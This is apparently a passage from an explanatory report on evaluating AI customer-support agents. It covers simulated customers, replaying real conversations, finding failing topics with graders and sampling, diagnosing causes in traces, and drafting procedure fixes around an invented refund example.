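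Simulated customers can also show less resistance than real customers who don't buy. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen gave a model everything said so far and had it write the customer's next message. The model imitated eventual buyers closely, but it showed resistance in only 13.5% of the messages it wrote for people who never bought, compared with 25.1% of those people's real messages. For example, when one real customer said "busy", the model asked about the price instead.

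Telling the model it could lose interest corrected the average but made buyers too reluctant. The error may be smaller in customer support, because those customers usually want the agent to succeed. But they do give up, and a simulated customer who never loses patience makes a long, repetitive procedure look harmless.

### How a helpful customer hides a fault

Suppose a customer of the invented company has two annual plans. One renewed five months ago, and the other, which costs $120, renewed ten days ago. The refund procedure requires the customer agent to look up "the customer's plan" and doesn't mention customers with more than one. To pass the test, the agent must refund $120.

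A cooperative simulated customer opens by naming the $120 plan, giving its renewal date and thanking the agent for its help. The agent looks up that plan, sees that it renewed within 30 days and pays the refund. The records are correct and the test passes.

A real customer might write only "you charged me again, I want it back". The agent then has to work out which plan the customer means, and the procedure has no step for that. The agent opens the first plan on the account, sees that it renewed five months ago and refuses the refund. The step was also missing in the cooperative conversation, but that customer had said which plan they meant.

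An angry customer can also expose a fault in the correction. For example, the second agent might add an instruction to ask which plan the customer means, and the angry customer might reply "the one you just took my money for" and demand to speak to a person. The customer-facing agent should then look for the latest charge, but it would repeat the question if it followed the new instruction too literally.

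Zhou, Sun and colleagues give a real example of the first difference, in which a person and GPT-4o each try to return the same air purifier. The person gives a name and postcode in three words, runs into an authentication error, can't say which order it was, and takes eight turns to finish. GPT-4o writes full sentences about what it knows and what it has forgotten, and finishes in three turns. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how often such large differences occur.

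It is hard to make simulated customers more realistic by instructing them to be difficult. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Over 50 tasks it became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its overall resemblance to people fell. When Seshadri and colleagues limited their simulator's politeness, its results moved closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those of Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. Because one simulated manner can't represent all customers, it is safer to run the refund test with cooperative, vague and angry simulated customers and report the three results separately.

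### Replaying real conversations

A company could replay messages from real customers instead of inventing customers. This preserves the original wording, spelling mistakes and anger. It works as long as the customer-facing agent behaves as it did in the recorded conversation, but corrections are meant to change its behavior.

In the original refund case, the customer agent wrongly refused a refund to a customer of three years, who answered that the plan had renewed ten days ago and that this was ridiculous. The corrected agent pays the $120, but the replay still sends the same angry answer, so the conversation no longer makes sense and a grader might conclude that the customer was unhappy with the refund. If the corrected agent instead asks whether the money should go back to the card, the recording contains no reply to that question. An exact replay therefore stops working as soon as the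 agent behaves differently. Stopping the recording there and grading only the agent's next message, much as Zendesk's software did, keeps the test coherent but doesn't show how the conversation would have ended.

Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a compromise used at Meta. Software extracts the customer's requests from a recorded conversation, along with their answers to the agent's questions. A language model then plays that customer. It must make all the original requests and no new ones, and it keeps the original wording where this still fits. If the agent asks something the recording doesn't answer, the simulated customer doesn't know the answer. This prevents invented facts, but a real customer would know some of these answers, such as which card they paid with. Luo and Gao also warn that rewording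 can change the tone, and they don't treat the result as equivalent to a real customer.

Another problem is that the recording shows how the customer reacted to the old agent. If the old agent refused the customer's request, a program that summarises the recording may describe an angry person. The simulated customer will then be angry with the corrected agent before anything has gone wrong, which would make the correction look worse than it is.

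Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, including this one. Others changed the user's goal, or made the user approve broken work or favour one agent. The researchers then checked whether existing methods for evaluating simulators gave the faulty versions lower scores. Three earlier sets of measures detected six, five and six of the ten faults, and their combined scores favoured simulators that approved broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, though the researchers had also chosen the faults. Their recordings came from people building projects such as web apps and games with an AI agent, not from customer service. Still, a support company has the same reason to worry about a simulated customer that approves whatever the agent has done.

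### Training a model to imitate customers

General-purpose models learn to be helpful, which may be why they make such obliging customers. Training models on what people actually write has so far given poor results, though it should make them more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models trained to simulate users or to sound human. None came closer to people than the best general-purpose models, and one sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The agent being tested succeeded less often with all four than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

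In the study by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, the only simulator trained for the job came last of six overall. These results may be due more to the models' small size than to training, since most of the trained models had only seven to nine billion parameters. None of these experiments trained a model on one company's support conversations and then tested it on that company's later customers, which would be the most relevant test here. Chen suggests training on the conversations of people who walked away, because general-purpose models seem to lack examples of customers losing interest.

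### Comparing two versions

If simulated customers make every agent score ten points too high, a company can still use them to choose between two versions, because the difference between the two scores stays the same. The comparison requires only that the simulator's error be about the same for both versions, which is a weaker assumption than that the scores themselves are accurate.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by the bank Nubank on an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. For each of four versions that had already served customers, the test compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones. A language model graded both sets on the same five criteria. The simulated customers wrote far more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of the real conversations, but in only 22% of the simulated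 ones. Even so, the same versions ranked best and worst in both sets, and only the middle two swapped places.

This is encouraging, but with only four versions, a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. When the researchers replaced the commercial simulator with a simpler one, made by prompting a language model directly, the best version ranked last. Some of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the commercial simulator.

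Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared a larger set of nine agents, ranked by a language model's estimate of how satisfied real users had been. The simulator that best reproduced this ranking put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulator with the highest overall score resembled real users more closely but got about 26 pairs right.

The errors don't cancel when the two versions differ in something that simulated customers react to wrongly. Chen found that after a sales pitch, 75% of simulated replies considered the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. A version that pitched more often would therefore gain an unfair advantage in simulation. In the refund example, a version that asks which plan the customer means and a version that guesses would score the same with simulated customers who always name the plan. The company might then keep the guessing version because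 its conversations are shorter.

Comparing agents also requires testing them with the same simulated customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed the model playing the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A company that upgraded its simulator between two tests could easily mistake such a rise for an improvement in its agent. Nubank keeps the simulator's settings fixed while it compares candidates, and uses the results only to decide which ones to try on real customers.

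## How failing topics are found in production conversations

Simulations only cover problems that a person or a model thought to simulate. Other problems first appear in conversations with real customers. The second agent searches these conversations for failing topics, which are groups of similar conversations that go badly more often than the rest. It compares how often topics go badly because every large topic contains some bad conversations. To make this comparison, it collects signs of trouble, grades conversations, groups the bad ones by theme and ranks the groups.

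Suppose the invented company has 100,000 conversations a month, of which 2,000 are about refunds. Because of the wrong date in the company's refund procedure, the customer agent wrongly refuses refunds to 100 customers a month who have renewed at least once. Those 100 conversations are 5% of the refund conversations but 0.1% of the total.

### Collecting signals and grading conversations

The easiest signals to collect are events the software already records, such as handoffs, low ratings and customers coming back with the same problem. A handoff isn't always a failure, since the invented company wants a person to decide on a $480 refund. Decagon has a tool that counts handoffs by trigger, so staff can pick out the unexpected ones. Ratings come only from customers who answer surveys. According to Fin's *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score*, these customers often hold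 extreme opinions, and customers in general score AI agents more harshly than they score people. A repeat contact is stronger evidence, but it arrives later, and the software has to match both the customer and the problem to the earlier contact.

The technical record can also look normal when the answer was bad. In *Improve AI agent quality with Bits Evals*, a post from the monitoring company Datadog, Hoover and Bevilacqua-Linn give the example of a support assistant that completes every tool call but still returns an unhelpful answer.

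Vendors therefore add a grader that reads the transcripts. Fin's grader gives a conversation a CX Score from 1 to 5 for how the customer felt about it. It looks for clear signs in six categories, including the quality of the answer, the customer's effort and strong emotion. It scores only closed chats and emails that contain enough evidence, not telephone calls. Decagon's Watchtower, as Jiang (2025) describes it, checks every conversation against criteria that the client writes in ordinary language.

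A grader's criteria determine which failures it can find. If a customer politely accepts a wrongful refusal, the conversation may get a middling CX Score. A grader could catch the refusal with the criterion "the agent counted the 30 days from the latest renewal", but a company that thought to write that criterion would probably also have noticed the mistake in its procedure.

### Grouping the bad conversations

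Decagon's Root Cause Analysis follows these steps closely. In *Introducing automatic optimization and Root Cause Analysis*, Islas (2026) explains that the feature takes the lowest-scoring conversations, analyses why they went badly, clusters the reasons and orders the clusters by volume. It then links each cluster to a part of the customer agent, such as a procedure, or to something the agent lacks, such as knowledge or a tool. In Islas's example, a user learns within minutes that 40% of poor conversations come from a gap in the agent's knowledge of the returns policy.

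Islas doesn't explain how the software forms the clusters, or how often a person would sort the conversations the same way. An earlier Decagon tool could assign one conversation to two causes, such as a card that didn't work and no clear way to reach a person. If the newer tool does the same, the shares can add up to more than 100%, and fixing the gap behind the 40% may leave many of those customers unhappy about the other cause.

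Sierra's *Explorer*, a post about the company's second agent, describes a sportswear company where a survey had shown that customers were less willing to recommend it than before. Explorer then found that the customer agent was handling one important kind of interaction too aggressively. Sierra gives no figures for the improvement that followed.

Fin's Operator can break down the results of the client's automatic quality checks by topic and look for patterns in the conversations that failed. A real-time analysis can include at most 250 conversations, and Fin doesn't explain how Operator chooses them.

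Software can also sort conversations into a fixed list of topics, but it may then file a new problem under an old topic. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested 22 models at Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software. Nine were decision models, which choose from a list of allowed answers and attach a probability to each. When a customer's request matched none of the listed topics, eight of the nine recognised this 6% to 27% of the time. The best general-purpose model did so 85% of the time. These requests were synthetic, so the rates may differ for real ones. At the invented company, a model with this weakness would file the first complaints about monthly plans under annual refunds, where they might go unnoticed.

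### How many alarms are false

Suppose the customer agent mishandles 2% of 100,000 conversations. A grader flags 90% of the bad conversations and 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled wrongly | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Handled correctly | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Only 27% of the conversations the grader flags are bad. It wrongly flags a small share of the good conversations, but good conversations outnumber bad ones 49 to 1. A company that treated the flagged share as its failure rate would report 6.7% when the true rate was 2%.

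The same grader can score much higher in a validation test if the test set has a larger share of bad conversations. Intercom's *CX Scores* reports that the company required its grader to reach an F1 score above 0.8 against human reviewers. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real failures that the grader finds. The grader in the table has an F1 of 0.41, but it would score 0.92 on a test set where half the conversations were bad, because it would have far fewer good conversations to flag by mistake. Intercom doesn't give the share of bad conversations in its test set, so its F1 threshold doesn't show how many alarms would be false in ordinary traffic.

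Grouping helps because real failures tend to cluster. Suppose the 100 wrongful refusals are the only faults among the 2,000 refund conversations. The grader flags 90 of them and 95 of the other 1,900 conversations, for a total of 185 alarms, or 9.3% of the topic. Password resets, with 20,000 conversations and no faults, produce 1,000 alarms, or 5%. Ranking topics by the share of conversations flagged would put refunds first, while ranking them by the number of alarms would put password resets far ahead. Fin shows the volume and average score for each topic and advises clients to look for large topics with poor scores.

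The fault is easier to see in smaller groups. If 125 of the refund requests come from customers who have renewed at least once, and 25 of those customers really did ask too late, the grader flags about 91 of the 125, or 73%. It flags 5% of the other refund requests.

This calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, which they may not be. A grader that treats anger as a sign of failure will flag many correct refusals of refunds requested on day 31, so late refund requests will look like a failing topic.

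One remedy is to have people check some of the alarms. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends using the model's cheaper ratings to help estimate the ratings experts would give. If an employee at the invented company read 200 randomly chosen alarms and found 54 real failures, the company could estimate that about 1,800 of the 6,700 were real. That estimate wouldn't include the 200 failures that the grader missed.

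Another remedy is to act only on confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger model. Laskar and colleagues tested decision models on yes-or-no questions about service quality and procedure. Three of the models were right 91% to 96% of the time when they gave their answer a probability of at least 90%.

### What a sample of 250 misses

A random sample of *n* conversations has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of missing a fault that occurs in a share *p* of all conversations. For a sample of 250, that probability is about 8% if the fault occurs in 1% of conversations and 78% if it occurs in 0.1%. The wrongful refusals occur in 0.1%, so an analysis like Operator's would usually include none of them if it sampled at random from all traffic. It would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

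One bad conversation in a sample isn't enough to show a pattern. If the second agent needs three similar cases before it reports a failing topic, a sample of 250 conversations will contain enough of them less than half the time, even when the fault occurs in 1% of conversations.

If someone asks about refunds, however, all 250 conversations would be about refunds. The fault is in 5% of refund conversations, so about 12 of the 250 would contain wrongful refusals, and the chance of missing them all would be negligible. The limit of 250 therefore matters much more for discovering an unknown problem than for investigating a known one.

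### Human quality review as a baseline

Human reviewers also work from samples, usually small ones. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) puts the typical share at less than 5% of calls, as does McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care*. In the analyst column *Too Much, Too Little, Too Late*, Jacobs (2026) recalls 2% as the old norm. These figures are rules of thumb from people who know the industry, not survey results, but they roughly agree. ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), which surveyed 207 US contact centres, found that 73% had trouble finding time to analyse their quality data.

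Contact centres designed this kind of review mainly to assess employees. In the same survey, 65% of managers called it very effective for judging staff and their training needs, but only 25% said the same about improving internal processes. A common quota is two to ten calls per employee per month, which makes no sense for a single AI agent that handles 100,000 conversations. Someone who read 2% of those, or 2,000, would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one of the wrongful refusals. They might not recognise it, because the agent's explanation sounds correct to anyone who doesn't check the renewal date.

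Reviewers also disagree with one another. In *Summarizing Behaviour* (Danieli et al., 2016), eight professional quality supervisors judged calls to an Italian technical help desk and to the Paris transport authority. Agreement was measured with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the Paris calls, kappa was 1.0 for whether the employee followed the opening procedure, 0.08 for whether they listened actively and asked relevant questions, and −0.13 for whether they used positive words. When two of the supervisors judged the same calls again weeks later, they mostly repeated their earlier verdicts, which suggests that supervisors disagreed because each applied a stable but different standard.

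Human raters can agree more closely when their instructions are clear. For *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, three people rated how fairly an agent had treated customers in 200 simulated complaints, and their ratings correlated at 0.77 to 0.83. The level of human agreement that a grader has to match depends on the question.

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with human annotators at checking summaries of 522 support cases, using an expert auditor's answers as the correct ones. The judge did better than the annotators on almost every measure and worked about 15 times as fast. But the questions were narrow, such as whether a summary covered the customer's issue. In an experiment cited in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, agreement between experts and models on 21 aspects of empathic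 communication ranged from 0.17 to 0.86.

In the Dialpad tests on real calls, the best models matched the company's stored answers to yes-or-no questions about quality and procedure 86% to 88% of the time. No model chose the right outcome of a call from 30 labels more than 55% of the time. Laskar and colleagues note that nobody documented how people produced the stored answers, so some of the errors may be in those answers.

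They also had models grade conversations handled by an AI agent and compared the grades with those of two stronger models. The two stronger models agreed with each other at only 0.62, so neither is a firm standard. Three decision models matched a stronger model's grades best on communication and efficiency, and least on whether the agent had stayed within its guardrails. Human reviewers may differ, since Danieli's supervisors agreed most about fixed procedures and least about manner. The measures are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that a grader that judges politeness reliably may still be unreliable about rules.

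Models can also be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 voice-agent conversations. One measure was whether the agent achieved the caller's goal despite mishearing something. On the telecoms calls, the models' average scores on this measure were roughly four to nine times the main human reviewer's. Two other reviewers also gave low scores. A second agent that started from the models' scores would have overlooked many of these calls. But the reviewers also disagreed with each other. When they counted how many turns the agent took to recover from an error, their averages for one set of calls were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9.

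### Four failures that are hard to find

A customer can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Suppose a customer asks the invented company's agent how long the refund period is, hears "60 days", says thank you and gives five stars. There is no handoff or complaint, and a grader that measures customer satisfaction will give a high score. The problem only emerges when the customer asks for the refund on day 45. An AI reader can find this error if it compares answers with the policy and doesn't make the same mistake as the customer agent. A human reviewer who knows the policy would spot it at once, but only if they happened to read that conversation.

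A customer can also give up silently, for example by closing the window when the agent asks for the order number a third time. Xiao, in *Always-on QA with Watchtower*, lists abandoned chats among the things Decagon's software can flag, but a customer who got what they needed may also leave without a word. Intercom designed its grader to default to neutral when the evidence is weak. This is reasonable for one conversation, but the grader may give neutral scores to a thousand conversations in which the customer gave up. A person reading the transcript also has difficulty telling why the customer left, although the third request is a clue.

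Later events often show whether a conversation failed, for instance if the customer phones the next day or cancels the plan. The second agent can also compare topics. If 30% of customers leave straight after one question, and 8% leave at the same point in conversations on other topics, the question is probably driving them away. With later records or this comparison, the second agent can find patterns of silent failure. A human reviewer would rarely see enough cases to do this. Some failures will still go undetected. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogues silent failures in one working agent system, but it includes only those its operators had finished investigating. As the paper points out, it therefore omits any failure that is still silent. A company's list of failing topics will also omit failures that nobody has detected.

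Some errors are rare but serious. Suppose the customer agent reveals one customer's address to another five times in 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 250 would miss all five cases 99% of the time, and a person reading 2,000 conversations would miss them all 90% of the time. An AI reader that checks every conversation for this error would probably find four or five. Even if it also flagged 0.1% of the good conversations, an employee would have only about 105 alarms to read. This works only if the company names the error in advance and sends each case straight to a person, since a ranking by volume would put a group of five last. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in software development, a frequent error that the agent recovers from may deserve less attention than a rare one with serious consequences. If nobody anticipated the error, neither a person nor an AI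 reader is likely to find it before an affected customer complains.

Finally, a fault can affect a small share of conversations in many topics. Suppose the agent reads 6/7 as 7 June when the customer means 6 July, and this spoils 0.5% of conversations in every topic. That makes 500 bad conversations a month, five times as many as the wrongful refusals, but no topic does worse than the others, so none counts as failing. A person reading 250 conversations would expect to see one or two and might dismiss them as isolated mistakes.

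Grouping by cause instead of subject can reveal such a fault. *When Errors Become Narratives* reports that its operators first sorted failures by where they happened, then abandoned that scheme because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs. Decagon's Root Cause Analysis also clusters the reasons for poor performance. It could find the date fault if it described the reason the same way each time, but it might instead create separate groups for wrong delivery dates, wrong renewal dates and wrong appointments. An AI reader that groups only by subject would miss the fault, as would most human reviewers.

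### What people lose by reading only the summary

The second agent's report gives a manager a list of groups, each with a name, a size and perhaps an explanation. The name may be wrong. One of Fin's six categories is feedback on the company's policies, including its refund rules. Suppose the second agent files the wrongly refused customers there and reports that long-standing customers dislike the refund policy. The manager doesn't intend to change the policy, so moves on. But in the transcripts, many of these customers write that their plan renewed ten days ago. Anyone who knows the 30-day rule would see that the customer-facing agent is applying the policy wrongly and that the customers aren't objecting to the policy itself.

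Employees can check the results, since Intercom's grader gives reasons and excerpts with every score and Decagon lets users open and examine a group. They can find false alarms and badly named groups this way, but not conversations that the grader passed by mistake, because those aren't in any group.

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, argue in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025) that people should read raw transcripts, or traces, before they see any automatic analysis. In their method, someone who knows the business reads at least 30 traces, writes free notes on anything that seems wrong, and then sorts the notes into categories, with a model's help if they like. An AI agent then searches the remaining traces for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The work continues until new traces stop changing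 the categories. Husain and Shankar suggest working from a pool of roughly 100 varied traces.

hamel.dev's *AI Evals* gives two reasons for people to read conversations before an agent suggests what went wrong. The agent's early suggestions can bias readers, who may then miss failures that depend on knowing the product. Reading also changes people's idea of what counts as good, which the guide calls criteria drift. In its example, a support agent passes refund requests to a person, as the policy requires, and only someone who reads several of these conversations realises how frustrating the process is for customers. A grader given the written policy would pass them all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly objects to starting with a ready-made grader, because it would apply somebody else's categories instead of discovering the system's own failures.

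The evidence for this method is mostly experience. In a podcast interview, *How to Master AI Evals*, Shankar describes a classroom demonstration in which ChatGPT reads a trace, declares the assistant correct and misses its faults. The demonstration shows that this can happen, but not how often, and newer models may do better. The method can also miss rare faults, since a random sample of 100 traces has a 37% chance of missing one that occurs in 1% of conversations. Husain and Shankar therefore use an agent to choose a varied set.

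Vendors argue that there are too many conversations to review by hand. A manager at the security company ADT, a client of Sierra, calls manual review impossible at hundreds of thousands of conversations, and a rough calculation supports this. The guide on hamel.dev allows half an hour for 20 to 50 outputs, or about a minute each, so the invented company's 100,000 monthly conversations would take about 1,700 hours, around a year's work for one person. Careful review takes much longer. Singh and colleagues report 24 to 36 minutes per case, partly because their reviewers compared each conversation with a text version and an ideal one. At the prices Laskar and colleagues measured, a model could judge each of the 100,000 conversations once for between $10 and $200 in total.

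Reading every conversation doesn't ensure that Watchtower catches every failure, though Jiang promises that with it "nothing slips through the cracks". The grader in the earlier example read all 100,000 conversations and still missed 200 of the 2,000 failures.

Much of the disagreement is about who decides what counts as a failure, since Husain and Shankar don't ask anyone to read every trace. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool in which a person annotates traces while an AI agent updates the list of failure types, checks earlier traces for each new type and chooses which traces to show next. The guide on hamel.dev also recommends including some random traces in every batch, because they may reveal failures that the current signals don't detect.

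At the invented company, an employee who read 30 conversations chosen at random from all traffic would have a 3% chance of seeing a wrongful refusal. If the second agent had first identified refunds as a topic with an unusual share of alarms, and the employee had read 30 refund conversations instead, the chance would be 79%.

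## From a failing topic to a drafted procedure change

A failing topic shows where the customer agent does badly, but not why. The second agent has to find the cause before it drafts a change, because rewriting a procedure won't repair a broken billing tool and may hide the fault.

### Five causes for one transcript

At the invented company, a customer writes that their $120 plan renewed ten days ago and asks for a refund. The agent checks the account, answers that the refund period has ended and apologises. Any of the causes in this table could produce that transcript.

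| Cause | What the trace shows | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule in the procedure | The lookup returned the right dates, and the agent counted from the plan's start, as the procedure told it to | Edit the procedure |
| Outdated help article | The agent relied on an article that gives the refund period as seven days | Correct the article |
| Broken tool | The billing lookup returned last year's renewal date | An engineer repairs the lookup |
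| Model error | The date and the rule were both right, but the agent miscounted the days | Let software do the counting, or use a better model |
| Unpopular policy | The customer bought the plan at a discount, and the company doesn't refund discounted plans | None, unless the company changes its policy |

The wrong fix can do more harm than the original fault. Suppose the lookup returns last year's date, and the second agent changes the procedure so that the customer agent accepts any date the customer gives. The wrongful refusals stop, but anyone can now get a refund by claiming a recent renewal. If the complaints are instead about the policy on discounted plans, a procedure change that reduces them will make the company pay refunds it had decided not to give.

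*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent called Walker whose operators sort its problems in a similar way, into gaps in the help documents, missing or incomplete data from tools, and missing rules about what the agent may decide or disclose. They send each problem to the specialists responsible, with a count of the conversations it affects. If the documents already contained the information, an editor points to the passage Walker missed, since a second article wouldn't help.

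Meituan sorts its food-delivery agent's failures by cause before retraining the model (Jiang et al.). It sends faults in procedures and tools to the people responsible for them, and trains the model only on its own mistakes. Without this step, a model that had correctly followed a bad procedure would learn to disobey procedures. Over five rounds of training, the share of conversations with a confirmed error fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model it was replacing. The sorting was only one part of the method, so the improvement can't be attributed to it alone.

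### Tracing the cause

According to Fin, its second agent, Operator, investigates a conversation by fetching the transcript, the customer-facing agent's reasoning, the content that agent used and its tool calls. Operator then looks up the articles, guidance and procedures that applied. If a procedure was involved, it compares the steps that ran, their order and their data with the written steps. When an employee says the customer-facing agent skipped a step, Operator checks whether the step was skipped before explaining why.

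In the refund case, the second agent can work backwards from the refusal. It finds the date that the customer agent compared with the 30-day limit, then checks whether that date came from the lookup and whether the lookup returned what the billing system holds. If both are true, it checks which rule the customer agent applied and where the rule came from. It can find all of this in the trace or the company's systems, but it needs the policy itself to check whether the rule is the one the company wants.

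Some traces leave out what the second agent needs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs may not contain enough evidence. For example, a log may record that the billing lookup ran at 10:04 and succeeded, but not what it returned. The second agent then can't distinguish a broken tool from a model that misread a correct answer.

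The reviewing agent also has to distinguish a missing rule from one that the customer agent ignored. In an example from *Meta-TTL* (2026), a simulated airline customer asks the agent to switch flights and names the card for the refund. The agent asks whether to proceed, the customer says yes and leaves, and the agent never makes the change. A second model found that the agent's guidance didn't cover customers who had already given full approval. It added a rule that the agent should make a permitted change as soon as the customer has clearly approved it. On the next attempt, it checked that the task succeeded and that the agent had followed the new rule. Without the second check, it might have credited the rule with a success that had another cause.

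Another way to test a suspected cause is to change one thing and rerun the conversation. If the customer agent still refuses the refund when it receives the correct renewal date, the lookup can't be the only fault. *DAAF* (2026) trains software on many such experiments, each replacing one editable part of an agent. On τ²-bench telecoms tasks it had not trained on, the software ranked the right part first in 80.72% of cases. Its replacements fixed 62.65% of the failed tasks and broke 3.23% of the tasks that had succeeded. However, it chose replacements from a prepared list, whereas a second agent usually has to write its own.

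### How often software finds the faulty step

Much of the research on diagnosis addresses the narrower question of where in a long trace the decisive mistake occurred. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defined the problem for this research and tested three methods on records of failed tasks in which several agents had worked together. A language model read the whole record at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half contained the mistake. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the exact step was right in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

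Newer methods do much better on the same benchmark, Who&When. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. It then marks suspicious events, follows their effects forward and looks for the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. It found the exact step in 52.7% of 184 failures.

Scores are higher still when researchers plant the errors, but they don't carry over to natural failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by their wording. The program found 90.86% of planted errors but only 27.06% of the errors in a set of natural failures. On another set of natural failures, the faulty step was among its top three 77.78% of the time, compared with 34.6% for a random ranking. A short list like this is useful to a second agent, which can test each step in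 turn.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to customer service. Its software turns the company's policy and tool descriptions into rules, checks every step against them and gives the violations to a language model. On 39 failed retail conversations from τ-bench, it found the exact step where the failure occurred in 42.7% of cases, versus 29.9% for the same model without the list of violations. It chose the right cause from nine categories 47% of the time.

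| Failures | Origin | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Best method in the original study | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Natural | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| τ-bench retail | Natural | Barke and colleagues | 42.7% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 traces | Planted | Deng and colleagues | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 traces | Planted | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |

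People are slower than the software but more consistent. Barke and colleagues' three annotators needed about 20 minutes for each retail conversation, while a cheaper version of the software cost $0.18 per trace. The annotators agreed closely on the causes in a sample of 30 traces, with an average kappa of 0.89. The most common cause in the retail conversations was that the agent lacked information it needed to complete the task, which accounted for a third of the failures. The researchers give a breakdown for two versions of the software, and neither ever identified this cause correctly.

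None of the nine categories covers a wrong instruction, because the researchers treat the policy as correct. If the software were given the faulty refund procedure as its policy, it would pass all the wrongful refusals, as a guardrail would.

Many service failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 596 failed τ-bench runs, checking after each step whether the right outcome was still possible. The agent did something that ruled it out in only 66 runs (11.1%). In most of the others it just stopped, often by passing the customer to a person. Benchmarks conventionally mark the last step of such a run as the faulty one, so a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, even though it ignores what happened in the run. The agent in this experiment failed 90% of its runs,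 and a stronger one may fail in other ways. But the wrongful refusals fit the pattern, since the company could still pay the refund. To fix them, the second agent needs to know which action was missing and which instruction would have produced it, which is much more useful than the number of the faulty step.

Imperfect diagnoses can still lead to better fixes. When Deng and colleagues gave their software's diagnoses to a system that writes instructions for agents, the agents' accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's own diagnoses.

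### Decagon's figures for diagnosis and building

Decagon reports much higher scores for its own second agent. In DuetBench, Lin gave Autopilot 90 diagnostic tasks, ranging from calculating a metric to explaining why customer satisfaction fell while the mix of customers was changing. The tasks would take a person between a minute and an hour, with a median of 15 minutes. Autopilot had to reach the right answer by the right method, and it passed every check on 93% of the tasks, compared with a human average of 83%.

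The people were recently certified Decagon employees who knew the software but were new to the work. The client companies were simulated, so nobody could draw on years of experience with a business. Lin doesn't say how many people took part. The 93% isn't comparable with the 14% to 53% for natural failures in the table, because many of Decagon's tasks involve finding patterns in data and none is described as finding one exact step in a trace.

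In another 44 tasks, Autopilot received untidy design documents and had to write the procedure and its tools from scratch, then generate simulations and pass them all. It succeeded on 45.5% of the tasks, compared with 23% for people given three hours. The people finished none of the medium or hard tasks, while Autopilot finished 57.1% of the medium and 30.8% of the hard tasks, each within an hour. The time limit probably explains part of the gap, since Lin writes that a new employee typically spends six to eight hours on one section of the certification exam.

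By September, Autopilot's score on the original building tasks had risen to 84.58%, according to Lin. No whole number out of 44 gives that percentage, so Decagon must have averaged several runs or changed how it counts. Decagon had also had this benchmark available for three months while developing Autopilot, and scores on a benchmark available during development tend to rise faster than ability on new tasks. On a harder benchmark, which includes updating existing agents when business requirements change, Autopilot scored 81.9% overall and 86.1% on building alone. Autopilot may therefore be worse at revising procedures, which is most of what a second agent does after launch, than at writing new ones.

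### The drafting loop

Once the second agent has found a cause, it drafts an edit. It tests the edit on the conversation that exposed the fault and on a regression set, which contains tests for things that already worked. Jiang writes that Autopilot uses the test results in its next draft, and that if a change doesn't bring a notable improvement, Autopilot "keeps cycling until it does". On DuetBench's building tasks, this took about 2.2 rounds.

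In the refund case, the second agent might draft this edit:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the date the customer's plan started. | Look up the date of the customer's latest payment. |
| 2 | If that date is more than 30 days ago, explain that the refund period has ended. | Unchanged |
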